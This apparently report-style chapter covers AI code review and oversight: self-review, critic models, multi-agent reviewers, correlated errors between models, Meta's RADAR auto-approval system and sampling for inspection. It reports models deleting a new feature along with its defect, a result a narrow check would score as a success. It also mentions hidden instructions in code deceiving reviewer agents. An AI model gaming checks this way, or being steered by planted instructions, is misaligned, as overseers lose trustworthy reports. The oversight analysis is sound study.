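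### Rereading compared with finding new evidence

A model reviewing its own work can look things up and run code as well as reread. If its report cites a made-up paper, rereading may only confirm that the title sounds plausible, while searching for the paper shows that it doesn't exist. Running a program can likewise reveal a crash that nobody would notice by reading the code.

Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, measured how much outside information helps. Three Claude models reviewed and repaired 25 pull requests with planted defects, either alone or with a list of findings from an automated checker. Wynter's company sells the checker. The models hadn't written the changes, so the experiment tests the effect of information, not leniency. Each model tried each pull request five times, and these are the results for the largest, Claude Fable 5.1:

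| Type of defect | Repaired alone | Repaired with the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Visible in the code | 14 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Breaks a project convention | 21 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Breaks a rule about the project's structure | 13 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Several defects | 8 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Rereading was enough when the fault was visible in the code, but not when the agent had to know a rule that was written elsewhere or not written down. The success rate rose from 45% to 93%, counting only repairs that also compiled and kept the new feature.

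The comparison favors the checker because it could detect all 31 planted defects. It would help much less with faults it has no rule for. The agents also had no tools for compiling code or running tests, which a developer would normally provide.

Without the findings, the models also edited pull requests that had no defect. On five of these, the smallest model made unnecessary edits in 64% of attempts and the other two did so every time. Most of these edits probably did no harm, but Fable deleted the new feature in 5 of 25 attempts. It also deleted the feature, and the defect with it, in 44 of its 125 attempts on faulty pull requests, which a team would record as successes if it checked only whether the defect was gone.

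Running code doesn't always add useful evidence either. In the Amazon study, nearly all reviewers wrote tests that ran, but this hardly changed their verdicts. At most 13% of a model's test suites failed the faulty version and passed the correct one.

A reviewer may also test its own fix instead of the program it was given. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes an agent that could run code and judged 300 small programs. It accepted none of the 157 faulty programs but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones (18%). In 168 of the 171 reviews in which it used commands, it ran only its own fix, which can show that the fix works but not that the original was faulty.

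A very small amount of outside information can help a model more than reviewing its work again. In the Amazon study, agents that continued to the next request repaired 8% to 30% of the tests they had just failed. Telling them once that verification had failed, with no details, raised this to 28% to 60%. Starting afresh without the message didn't help. For the two models tested further, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of the bare message.

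When Cuadron and Gupta rejected the agents' correct work at random, about 98% of the needless repairs left it working. Agents that can run their tests after each edit therefore seem much less likely to spoil good work than the models in Zhang's study that only reconsidered their answers.

These figures give a rough estimate of what self-review would do for Opus 5.5, which got 84% of requests right. It rejects 9% of its own faulty code, and it repaired 60% of failed tests after a message. If it wrongly rejects 8% of its correct code and spoils 2% of what it rejects, f is 0.16%, and the share of requests it gets right rises from 84% to about 84.7%. The estimate combines rates from different tests and models, but it suggests that self-review of finished code now does little harm and little good. The gain is small mainly because the model misses most of its own faults. If an outside check found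 every fault and the agent still repaired 60% of them, the share it gets right would rise to about 94%.

An agent can also rely too heavily on an outside check. One of Wynter's pull requests broke four calls to the same function, but the checker reported only one of them. Without the checker's report, the smallest model repaired all four calls in every attempt, but with the report, it repaired only the reported call in four attempts out of five. Wynter suggests telling the agent to look for related problems that the checker didn't report.

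## When another model reviews the work

A model that reviews its own code tends to repeat the assumption that caused the fault, while a different model may not. Several companies now offer AI reviewers that can check every pull request with one or more models.

### From CriticGPT to everyday use

An early example is CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code, which OpenAI presented in 2024. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, by McAleese and colleagues, describes how contractors inserted subtle bugs into code from ChatGPT and wrote the comments a good reviewer would have made. On naturally occurring bugs, human judges preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code.

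However, the critic model reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone, and reported fewer imaginary ones. In most later products, too, the model searches and a person decides which findings to act on.

AI review has since become routine. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, Copilot now does more than one in five code reviews on GitHub. Anthropic released its Code Review product in March 2026 and a beta of Claude Ship, another set of agents that review pull requests, in November (Smith, 2026, *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*).

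### How Anthropic's Code Review works

Anthropic's product documentation, *Code Review*, describes a system in which several agents read a new pull request and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. The system then checks each possible fault against how the code behaves, removes duplicates and ranks the rest by severity.

Suppose a change lets the web shop's address form accept apostrophes. One agent reports that an attacker could now inject commands into the database. If the verification step finds that the database code already treats every name as plain text, it drops the report. Otherwise, the developer sees a comment on the relevant line explaining how the system confirmed the problem.

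Each comment has one of three labels. "Important" means a bug to fix before merging, "nit" means a minor issue, and "pre-existing" means a bug that was there before the change. By default, the system looks for bugs that would break production and ignores formatting and missing tests. A team can change this with a file of instructions, for example to allow at most five nits per review.

The system doesn't approve or block changes, so a developer can merge despite an important finding unless the team has set up its own rule to block the merge. A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15–25. The system assigns more agents to large changes.

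Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) gives two examples of what the automated reviewer finds. A one-line change to a live service looked routine but would have broken its login, and the engineer later said they wouldn't have noticed. In TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, the reviewer found an older bug that was silently wiping stored encryption keys, in code next to the code under review.

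### Why more comments don't mean more faults found

The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it began using Code Review, but that increase doesn't show whether reviews caught more faults. Suppose 20 of every 100 pull requests are faulty, and people used to comment on 16 and find 10 of the faults. A system that comments on 54 might find 18 faults, or it might find the same 10 and add dozens of comments about minor issues and old bugs.

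The changes may also have grown longer. Anthropic's code output per engineer rose by 200% in the year before the announcement. Code Review reports issues on 84% of changes over 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, but on only 31% of those under 50 lines.

Anthropic also reports that engineers mark less than 1% of findings as incorrect. This is encouraging, but the true error rate could be higher because engineers can ignore a comment they disagree with. If they mark only one in 20 wrong findings, a rate of 1% would mean that 20% of findings are wrong. Clinton attributes the company's growing confidence to requiring agents to write a proof that each finding is valid. He presumably means a demonstration or a reasoned argument, since a formal proof for every comment would take a lot of work.

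In the retrospective test, automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. This is better evidence because these bugs did cause harm. People and tests had already missed all of them, so catching a third is a substantial addition to the existing checks.

But two thirds would still have escaped, and catching a bug helps only if an engineer believes the comment and fixes the code. The estimate may also be too high. Clinton writes that the review agents can look up past incidents, which would make the test much easier if they had access to records of the incidents used in it.

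### Precision and recall

Precision and recall together describe a reviewer much better than a count of its comments. Precision is the share of its comments that point to real faults. Recall is the share of all faults in the work that the reviewer finds, which is the catch rate counted per fault instead of per output.

A reviewer can usually raise one by lowering the other. Suppose 100 pull requests contain 50 faults, and a team tries three settings for how sure the reviewer must be before it comments:

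| Setting | Comments | Faults found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 16 | 15 | 94% | 30% |
| Medium | 40 | 30 | 75% | 60% |
| Loose | 100 | 40 | 40% | 80% |

The extra comments from the loose setting are much less precise than its average. Moving from medium to loose adds 60 comments, of which only 10 (17%) are right. If dismissing a wrong comment takes 10 minutes, finding those 10 extra faults means spending more than eight hours on the 50 wrong comments. That may be worthwhile for software that handles payments, but not for a prototype.

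Wrong comments can also make developers ignore the right ones. Engineers using review agents on live projects report that noisy comments hurt productivity and slow adoption, according to *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark for such agents.

### How many faults review agents find

On independent benchmarks, review agents miss most problems. The best of the nine agents in CR-Bench-v2 detected about a third of known defects. In *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), eight models reviewed 350 pull requests and detected 15–31% of the issues human reviewers had raised. In that test, the models saw only the changed lines, so they couldn't catch conflicts with other files.

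*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on tasks built from human reviews. Together, the agents solved only about 40% of the tasks. This test and Kumar's are both from March 2026, so newer models may do better.

GitHub reports higher figures from its own benchmark, ReviewBench. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) describes the benchmark as built on representative GitHub pull requests, with an answer key drawn from several sources. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the best single-model setup caught 61.3% of critical bugs.

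These percentages aren't directly comparable because the benchmarks use different definitions of what a reviewer should find. Anyone who understands the code can often spot a critical bug, but a human comment may express a preference that an outsider couldn't guess, so a reviewer that doesn't make the same comment hasn't always missed a fault. LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, built a separate benchmark, also called ReviewBench, from its trusted reviewers' comments. Hollon (2026) explains in *Evaluating code review agents with ReviewBench* that few public benchmarks reflect the company's standards.

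Answer keys also omit real faults, which makes precision look worse than it is. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) uses 200 pull requests with 1,505 comments that more than 80 senior engineers helped to check. An agent's comment counts as correct if it raises the same concern as one of those comments at the same place in the code. If an agent makes ten comments, and four match while three others describe real faults that the engineers overlooked, its measured precision is 40% but its true precision is 70%.

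Many organisations that publish benchmarks also sell AI reviewers. Even *CodeReviewBench* (2026), funded by the AI company Martian, bases part of its answer key on data from two companies whose tools it tests, although the researchers audited and revised the data first. A team choosing a reviewer would learn more by testing candidates on its own past changes, including some that later caused problems.

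### How developers respond to CodeRabbit

Developers' replies to review comments show which findings they want as well as which are right. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied comments by CodeRabbit, a widely used review agent, in 239 GitHub repositories from September 2023 to September 2025. They analysed the 31,073 comments that received a reply. Developers accepted 36.4% of these, discussed another 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%.

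| Reason for rejection | Share of rejected comments |
|---|---|
| The reported issue wasn't a real fault | 43.3% |
| The developer had chosen the imperfect solution on purpose | 23.7% |
| The developer preferred a different style | 18.3% |
| The suggestion was outside the purpose of the change | 10.0% |
| Someone had already dealt with the issue | 4.7% |

In one case, CodeRabbit suggested adding error handling to a new function, and the developer replied that the prototype didn't need any yet. In another, it flagged an endless loop that couldn't occur because the server controlled when the loop stopped.

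The acceptance rate is therefore much lower than the precision. Deliberate compromises and matters of preference account for 42% of the rejections, or about 24% of all comments, and Lin and colleagues class these comments as valid. Adding them to the accepted comments brings the valid share to about 60%. Even this isn't an exact measure of precision, because developers can be wrong when they dismiss a warning.

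Fewer than one in ten of CodeRabbit's comments in these repositories received a reply, so the comments with replies are an unusual sample. Developers may fix an obvious bug without replying, or ignore a useless comment. GPT-5.1 sorted most of the replies, with instructions to count any reply without agreement, action or a question to a colleague as a rejection. Its labels agreed substantially with the researchers' on a sample of 297.

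CodeRabbit focuses on faults far more than human reviewers do. Missing or incorrect functionality accounted for 43.3% of its comments, while defects accounted for only 14% of the comments that Bacchelli and Bird classified at Microsoft. The categories differ somewhat, but the gap is large. CodeRabbit's comments about functionality were more likely to be invalid than its comments about maintainability.

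Over the two years, the agent's acceptance rate rose by an average of half a percentage point a month, and invalid suggestions made up a shrinking share of the rejections. A growing share were deliberate compromises, so the remaining problem is increasingly knowing what the developer intended.

Lin and colleagues also trained small models to predict which comments developers would reject, with an F1 score of up to 76%. A team could use such a model to hide comments before anyone reads them. But the model would learn which comments developers dislike as well as which are false, so it might hide valid warnings that developers tend to dismiss.

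### Pull requests that only agents review

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Ferdous, et al., 2026) compares agents with human reviewers by whether projects merged the changes, using 3,109 pull requests from the AIDev collection. Its main comparison covers pull requests whose recorded comments included no formal approval or request for revisions.

| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging |
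|---|---|---|---|
| Only review agents | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% |
| Mostly agents | 117 | 63.2% | 14.5% |
| Agents and people equally | 604 | 61.1% | 21.2% |
| Mostly people | 278 | 68.0% | 14.7% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% |

The researchers suspected that useless comments led developers to give up. They examined the 98 pull requests that had comments only from agents and were closed without merging. For each one, they calculated a signal ratio, the share of comments about serious matters such as crashes, security, performance or maintainability. They identified these comments by keywords and checked the matches by hand. The ratio was 30% or lower in 60.2% of the pull requests.

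This doesn't show that noise caused the failures, because the researchers didn't calculate the ratio for merged pull requests, which may have had just as many useless comments. The keywords also identify a comment's subject better than its value. For example, the comment "This turns O'Brien into OBrien" describes a real bug without using any alarming word.

A more likely explanation for much of the gap is that changes nobody wants get no human comments and don't get merged. This fits the merge rates, which are above 60% in every group where a person took part, even when agents wrote most of the comments. Also, the most frequent reviewer among the 98 failures was GitHub's security bot, which reviewed 36 of them. It posts warnings from code scanners and isn't meant to judge a whole change.

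The paper cites more direct evidence that developers trust agents' comments less. In a large earlier analysis, developers addressed 60% of human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of comments from review agents, depending on the agent.

### Voting on findings or checking them

Running several reviewers on the same change raises recall but also collects all their false alarms. To deal with these, GitHub's Copilot now groups the findings of four reviewers in its cheapest tier, Lite, and publishes only those that enough of them report. In the Balanced and Max tiers, an additional AI reviewer checks the findings.

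Suppose each of four reviewers has a 50% chance of noticing a real fault and a 10% chance of raising a particular false alarm, independently of the others:

| Votes needed | Real fault published | False alarm published |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 34% |
| 2 | 69% | 5% |
| 3 | 31% | 0.4% |

Requiring two votes removes most of the false alarms but loses a quarter of the real faults, including any that only one reviewer can recognise. Voting also fails when all the reviewers lack the same information. In an example from GitHub, a reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing, but a separate file already handled missing products. Four reviewers who hadn't read that file might all give the same warning, and the false alarm would pass the vote. An additional reviewer who checks the relevant files can drop such warnings and confirm real faults that only one reviewer saw.

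Pogorelec reports these figures from GitHub's tests:

| Tier | Reviewers | Issues caught (estimate) | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 4, with voting | 57% | $0.19 | About 4 minutes |
| Balanced | 3, plus one to check | 61% | $1.18 | About 4 minutes |
| Max | 8, plus one to check | 67% | $7.90 | 12 minutes |

Balanced had the highest precision, with 75% of its comments pointing to real issues. GitHub tested Max on 30,000 reviews at GitHub and Microsoft, and the other tiers on 1.4 million pull requests that included outside projects. Part of the difference between tiers may therefore reflect differences in the code reviewed. Max costs nearly seven times as much as Balanced for six more percentage points of recall. A team would probably want it only for a final check on important changes, which is what GitHub designed it for.

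### When two reviewers miss the same fault

Extra reviewers help much less when they make the same mistakes. Suppose 10% of outputs are faulty and each of two reviewers misses 30% of the faults. With one reviewer, 3% of all outputs are escaped errors. With both, the result depends on how often the second misses a fault that the first has missed:

| Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses | Escaped errors, as a share of all outputs |
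|---|---|
| 30% (independent) | 0.9% |
| 50% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 2.4% |
| 100% | 3.0% |

The second reviewer then catches only a fifth of the faults that the first one missed, even though it catches 70% of faults when working alone. A weaker reviewer that missed half of all faults, but independently of the first, would be more useful. Only 1.5% of outputs would then be faulty and pass both reviews.

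Two reviewers with no shared bias can still miss the same faults, because some faults are harder to find. Suppose half the faults are easy and each reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer misses 50%. Each reviewer then misses 30% of all faults. If their misses are independent within each group, 13% of all faults get past both reviewers, compared with 9% if their misses were independent across all faults.

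Shared errors also make agreement look more reassuring than it is. The two reviewers in the example disagree about 42% of the faulty outputs if their misses are independent, but about only 12% if the second misses 80% of what the first missed. A team that judges its reviewers by how rarely they disagree would prefer the pair with shared misses, which lets through more than twice as many faults.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) looks for shared errors without an answer key by counting contradictions. A model that accepts both a claim and its opposite must be wrong about one of them, so two models that contradict themselves on the same claim share an error. But the method can't detect an error that both models make consistently, and error-rate bounds calculated from agreement between models also fail in such cases. Finding those errors takes outside evidence, such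 as a test or a known fault.

### How similar models' mistakes are

Language models' mistakes overlap far more than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same answer. On one set of questions, they did so 60% of the time. If models picked wrong answers at random on questions with four options, the figure would be 33%.

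The overlap was higher for models from the same developer or with the same architecture. It was also higher for more accurate models, so choosing the two most accurate may not give a team the best pair of reviewers.

Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Their measure of similarity corrects for the agreement expected from two accurate models and accounts for the probability each assigns to every answer. They found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves.

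Neither result measures how many faults two code reviewers will both miss. The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, and doesn't measure how often both are wrong. Two reviewers who both accept a faulty change have necessarily given the same wrong verdict, so the relevant figure is how often both accept one.

The problem may extend beyond ordinary language models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a different kind of AI judge, on grading work against written criteria. The two kinds of judge made correlated errors, even with each vendor's more expensive versions. The language models repeated nearly all the errors that one decision model made with high confidence. The researchers note that the judges may have applied the criteria too literally or lacked conventions that the human graders never wrote down. If so,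 better instructions would help more than another judge.

Mixing models modestly improves code review. On GitHub's ReviewBench, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of critical bugs at a budget of $3 per review, compared with 61.3% for the best single-model setup at the same budget. That cuts missed critical bugs by about 13%, although the benchmark has only 219 pull requests, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

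Many bugs still escaped both models, and adding reviewers doesn't seem to solve this. If each of the eight reviewers in Copilot's Max tier caught only 30% of issues and their misses were independent, together they would find 94%, but GitHub estimates that Max finds 67%. Some of the gap may be real findings that the additional reviewer wrongly dropped, but much of it is probably issues that all eight missed.

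A different model can also help while the agent is still working. GitHub's Rubber Duck feature uses GPT-5.4 to check Claude's work for unsupported assumptions, overlooked cases and conflicting requirements. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* reports that this review closed 74.7% of the gap between Claude Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus on a coding benchmark. Each Claude model was tested alone for comparison, so some of the gain might have come from a second review by any model. *Autonomous Code Review* (2026), which used hidden tests to score review by another provider's model, also cautions that its result applies only to one simulated workflow.

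### Whether narrow reviewers have separate blind spots

Clinton argues that several agents, each with a narrow task and its own context, work much better than one general reviewer, partly because "they do not share biases and blindspots". The evidence supports a weaker version of that reason. GitHub observed that separate runs of the same model find different bugs, and an agent that looks only for access problems is less likely to be distracted by other kinds. One agent's mistaken reasoning also can't influence another agent that never sees it.

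But separate contexts don't give agents different knowledge. If Claude lacks a fact, such as how a library handles apostrophes, every Claude reviewer will probably lack it too, whatever its task. In Cuadron and Gupta's tests, several models were lenient towards their own code even in fresh environments. Since Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, Claude agents that review it are mostly reviewing code that Claude wrote.

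Narrow tasks can also mean that fewer agents look for each fault. If only one agent checks for access problems, the others are unlikely to catch one that it misses. A fault that falls outside every agent's task may get no attention. The voucher that a customer can use twice could be missed this way, because it is neither a crash nor an obvious security hole.

Clinton adds that if one agent makes a mistake or an attacker compromises it, the others can catch the problem. This is plausible for accidental mistakes but less convincing for attacks, because if instructions hidden in a code change deceive one copy of Claude, they may well deceive the rest.

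A team could test how independent two reviewers are by giving both the same changes with planted faults. Suppose the second reviewer misses around 30% of all the faults. If it also misses around 30% of the faults that the first missed, the two are close to independent. If it misses 80% of those, the team should replace one of the reviewers with a different model, a test or a person who knows the project. Anthropic already has much of what it needs for this, since Clinton's team tries to slip malicious changes past each new AI reviewer before letting it comment without human approval.

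## Deciding which outputs a person must see

Automated reviewers miss faults and people can't read everything, so a team has to choose which outputs get a person's attention. Sending an output to a person is worth the cost if

p × c × H > R

where p is the chance that the output still contains a fault after the automated checks, c is the chance that the person catches it, H is the harm it would do, and R is the cost of the review.

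Suppose a review costs $25. An attentive reviewer catches 70% of the remaining faults, and a tired one catches 10%:

| Change | Chance of a fault | Harm if it escapes | Value of an attentive review | Value of a tired review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording a comment in the code | 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $0.07 | $0.01 |
| The web shop's address form | 1 in 100 | $5,000 | $35 | $5 |
| Payment code | 1 in 100 | $500,000 | $3,500 | $500 |

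The payment code is worth reviewing even when the reviewer is tired, the address form only when the reviewer is paying attention, and the comment never. Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of faults than usual, because the automated checks have already removed the easy ones. In Anthropic's study of planted commands, testers refused only about 5% of those that the classifier had let through.

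The formula leaves out what colleagues learn from a review. Nobody knows p or H for a particular change, so companies estimate the risk from things they can observe, such as where the change came from and which files it modifies.

### How Meta's RADAR routes a change

In May 2026, Adams and colleagues described RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), a Meta system that accepts some code changes without human review and sends the rest to people. Meta had been producing more code than it could review, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

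Suppose RADAR receives two changes from agents. One deletes a function that no other code uses, and the other lets an address form accept apostrophes.

RADAR first checks the source of each change. Some changes come from programs that apply a fixed rule, such as replacing an old function name everywhere. People approve such a program once, and its changes then skip both the risk score and the model's review. Programs that use a language model may produce something different each time, so RADAR examines each of their changes. It also examines each change from RACER, Meta's agent for routine maintenance, which follows runbooks (prewritten instructions for one kind of change, such as deleting unused code). RACER lands about 3,000 changes a week, 59% of them without revisions by people.

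Eligibility rules then exclude some changes regardless of quality. People must review changes to open-source code, code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (a US law on financial reporting) and any code that needs additional approvals. RADAR permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas. It also blocks runbooks with words such as "test" in their names, so that agents can't alter Meta's testing system unsupervised. The deletion passes if its runbook has a good record. The address form goes to a person at this point because it was a one-off request and didn't come from an approved source.

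A machine-learning model then scores the risk that the deletion will cause a production incident, meaning a failure in the live systems. If the score is low enough, a language model reads the code and sorts each part of the change into safe or risky categories. Removing unused code, formatting and adding tests count as safe. Bugs, security holes, slow code and large structural changes count as risky. The language model accepts the change only if every part is safe and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.

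RACER adds further protection through deterministic checks. It builds and tests the code as it works, and tries again when something fails. The approved change then waits for a set time before it lands, in case someone rejects it.

Changes by human authors follow a similar path. The author must have an eligible role and belong to an on-call rotation. Interns must also have worked at Meta for at least 60 days. If the change passes, the author can land it immediately and a colleague reviews it later. RADAR then applies stricter criteria to decide whether to waive that later review. Authors can always ask for a human reviewer instead.

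### Percentile thresholds, track records and daily caps

RADAR expresses its risk thresholds as percentiles. At a threshold of P20, a change qualifies only if its risk score is among the lowest 20% of all changes. The default for human authors is P5. Most agents get P20, and runbooks with a strong safety record get P50.

RADAR is stricter with people than with established agents. A runbook makes the same kind of change repeatedly, so Meta can judge it by its record. A person's record is a weaker guide, because the same person may fix a spelling mistake one day and rewrite the login system the next.

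A percentile ranks changes against each other and doesn't give the probability of an incident. If all of a company's code became riskier and the company recalculated the ranking, half of the changes would still fall below P50. Each organisation within Meta can also set its own thresholds. One has effectively switched off the risk score for agents' changes and relies on the language model's review instead.

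A runbook qualifies only if it has caused no production incidents in the past 60 days, has a minimum number of landed changes, and has low rates of human rejection and of reverts (changes undone after landing). If two runbooks produced identical code, RADAR would block the one with a history of reverts.

Daily caps limit the damage if a runbook with a good record starts making bad changes, for example after a model upgrade. The caps range from 10 to 2,000 changes a day, so if nobody notices a problem for three days, a runbook can land at most 30 bad changes under the lowest cap and 6,000 under the highest.

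### Why the low incident rate doesn't show that RADAR reviews better than people

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them by the time of the paper, with a peak of about 25,000 reviews a day. The landed changes had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance.

However, RADAR chooses the safest changes, which would cause fewer incidents whoever reviewed them. Suppose that, without any review, 50,000 low-risk changes would cause 4 incidents and 50,000 risky ones would cause 200. If RADAR and human reviewers each stopped half of the incidents in their own group, 2 and 100 would remain. RADAR would look fifty times as safe, even though both were equally effective. If RADAR stopped none, 4 and 100 would remain, and it would still look twenty-five times as safe.

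The risk score seems able to produce a difference this large. In an example Adams and colleagues give, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then cause incidents at less than one thirteenth of the rate of the flagged ones. Selection would also explain why incidents fell much more than reverts did, because the score mainly predicts incidents, while people may revert a harmless change because they don't want it.

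Meta's way of counting also makes RADAR look somewhat better. Meta calculates both rates over all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including those it didn't land, and a change that never lands can't cause an incident. If every incident and revert came from the 331,720 changes that RADAR landed, the rates per landed change would be 1.6 times as high, or about half the comparison group's rate for reverts and 1/31 of its rate for incidents. But some of the remaining changes probably landed after a person reviewed them, and the comparison group may also include changes that never landed.

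A fair test would randomly send half of the changes that qualify for RADAR to human reviewers. If one low-risk change in 10,000 causes an incident, each group would need 300,000 changes to produce about 30 incidents. At ten minutes per change, the reviewers would spend 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person.

Meta has some evidence on what those reviewers would have added. Experts examined every incident among RADAR's changes, and according to a footnote, "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". This presumably means that human review wouldn't have caught any of them, though the wording is loose. The verdict is more convincing because hindsight usually makes faults look more obvious than they were. But the experts were judging a system their own company had built, and the paper doesn't give the number of incidents. If there were only five, human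 reviewers might catch as many as 45% of such incidents and still have a 5% chance of missing all five (0.55^5).

The effect of relaxing the thresholds is also unclear. Meta raised one threshold from P25 to P50, after which RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues report no loss of safety, but their published rates cover all 535,290 changes. The newly eligible changes are riskier than the ones RADAR accepted before, and the combined rates could hide a rise in incidents among them.

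The figures do show that Meta can land hundreds of thousands of changes without human approval and have far fewer incidents than with the rest of its code. That may be enough for a manager deciding where to send reviewers, but it doesn't support using RADAR on the riskier half of changes.

### The "over 330%" reduction in time

Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR reduces the median time from submitting a change to closing it by "over 330%", which can't be right because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. Houck takes the figure to mean that changes close 3.3 times as fast, a reduction of about 70%. If Meta meant that human-reviewed changes take 330% longer, they take 4.3 times as long, and the reduction is 77%.

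Changes spent only 35% less time waiting for review and being reviewed, which suggests that much of the saving came from other steps, such as revising the change or landing it after approval. Simple changes need less revision whoever reviews them, so the saving may partly reflect which changes RADAR selected.

### How many accepted outputs to inspect

A team that accepts outputs automatically can inspect some of them afterwards to estimate how many are faulty. If a share p of outputs is faulty, the chance that n random outputs include no faulty ones is

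(1 − p)^n

If 1% of outputs are faulty, a random sample of 300 has a 4.9% chance of containing no faults (0.99^300). A reviewer who finds no faults in such a sample can therefore be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%. More generally, finding no faults in n random outputs gives 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly 3/n.

| Fault rate to rule out | Clean outputs needed | Time at 10 minutes each |
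|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 5,000 hours |

The total number of outputs hardly affects how informative a sample is, as long as the sample is a small part of the total. This makes sampling very attractive at high volume. A sample of 300 is only 1.2% of the outputs on RADAR's busiest day, but it is as informative as a sample of 300 from a much smaller company.

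But inspection is impractical for ruling out rare faults. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 outputs, ruling it out takes about 30,000 inspections, or two and a half years of one person's work. If such a fault could wipe a customer database, the team needs a way to prevent it, such as a proof, a limit on what the agent can access, or a person who approves every output that touches the database.

The calculation also assumes that inspectors notice every fault. If they catch only a share c of faults, a clean sample of n outputs rules out only fault rates above 3/(n × c). With a catch rate of 70%, 300 clean outputs put the fault rate below about 1.4%. With a catch rate of one third, similar to that of the doctors who checked AI-drafted messages, the limit is 3%. Inspectors should therefore spend more time on each output than ordinary reviewers do, which is possible because they have fewer to read.

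The same arithmetic applies to a runbook's 60-day record at Meta. A runbook that lands 10 changes a day lands 600 in that time, so a clean record rules out an incident rate above 0.5%. If Meta then raised the runbook's cap to 2,000 changes a day, a 0.5% rate would mean 10 incidents a day. Another 60 clean days at 2,000 a day would rule out a rate above about 1 in 40,000. It therefore makes sense to raise a cap in steps, with a new observation period after each one.

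Some runbooks also qualify by luck. If 100 runbooks each cause an incident once in 600 changes on average, about 37 of them will get through 600 changes without one, even though they are no safer than the rest. RADAR's other requirements, such as a low revert rate, reduce this problem, because reverts are presumably more common than incidents and so reveal a bad runbook sooner.

### Sampling risky outputs more heavily

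Inspectors find more faults if they concentrate on the outputs most likely to have them. Suppose a system has accepted 10,000 changes. Of these, 1,000 are high-risk and 1% of them are faulty, while 9,000 are low-risk and 0.1% of them are faulty. The team has time to inspect 300:

| High-risk changes inspected | Low-risk changes inspected | Faults found on average | Low-risk fault rate ruled out by a clean sample |
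|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (random sample) | 270 | 0.6 | Above 1.1% |
| 250 | 50 | 2.6 | Above 5.8% |
| 300 | 0 | 3.0 | None |

Putting most of the review effort into high-risk changes finds more than four times as many faults as reviewing a random sample, but it teaches the team little about whether its risk score is right. Suppose the score overlooked some kind of fault and 400 of the low-risk changes were faulty. A team that inspected only high-risk changes would never find out, and a team that also sampled 50 low-risk changes would still have a 10% chance of finding none of the faulty ones.

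A sensible compromise is to choose most of the sample by risk and the rest at random. To estimate the overall fault rate, the team then has to weight each finding by the number of changes it represents. In the second row, each high-risk change stands for 4 others like it and each low-risk change for 180. One fault in the low-risk sample therefore suggests 180 faults in total. That estimate is very rough, but it is a good reason to inspect more low-risk changes.

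Sampled outputs should also be recent. A clean sample from last month says little about an agent that has since received a new model.

### Planted faults

Seeded errors help when real faults are rare, because a team can plant as many as it needs. Suppose a team adds 50 faulty changes to an automated reviewer's queue, and the reviewer stops 35 of them. Its catch rate is 70%, with a plausible range of 56% to 81%. If the team knows from other evidence that about 1% of incoming changes are faulty, it can estimate that 0.3% of all incoming changes are faulty and get past the reviewer. To show a rate that low by inspecting random outputs, the team would have to check a thousand and find no faults.

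Planted faults can also test the human inspectors. If inspectors find 35 of 50 planted faults (70%) and 14 real ones in the same batch, the batch probably contained about 20 real faults (14/0.7), of which about 6 remain.

Both estimates assume that planted faults are as easy to find as real ones. Planted faults are often easier to find, because the person who plants a fault has to think of it first, and many real faults come from something nobody thought of. Reusing faults that caused past incidents helps, as long as the reviewer can't look them up. The team also needs a reliable way to remove every planted fault before release.

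### Risk tiers and trial periods at Anthropic

According to Clinton, Anthropic divides its code into tiers by risk and decides how much to automate for each tier. It reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code, and in some codebases people must approve every change. This is cruder than RADAR's scoring of individual changes, since a spelling correction in a critical system still needs a person. But it is easy to understand, and an agent can't get around it by making a dangerous change look routine.

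In the other tiers, Anthropic tests its software against rules such as "user A can never read user B's data", and these tests can trigger additional human reviews. Clinton doesn't say how large the company's risk-weighted samples of automated approvals are or how many faults they have revealed, so outsiders can't apply the calculations above to Anthropic.

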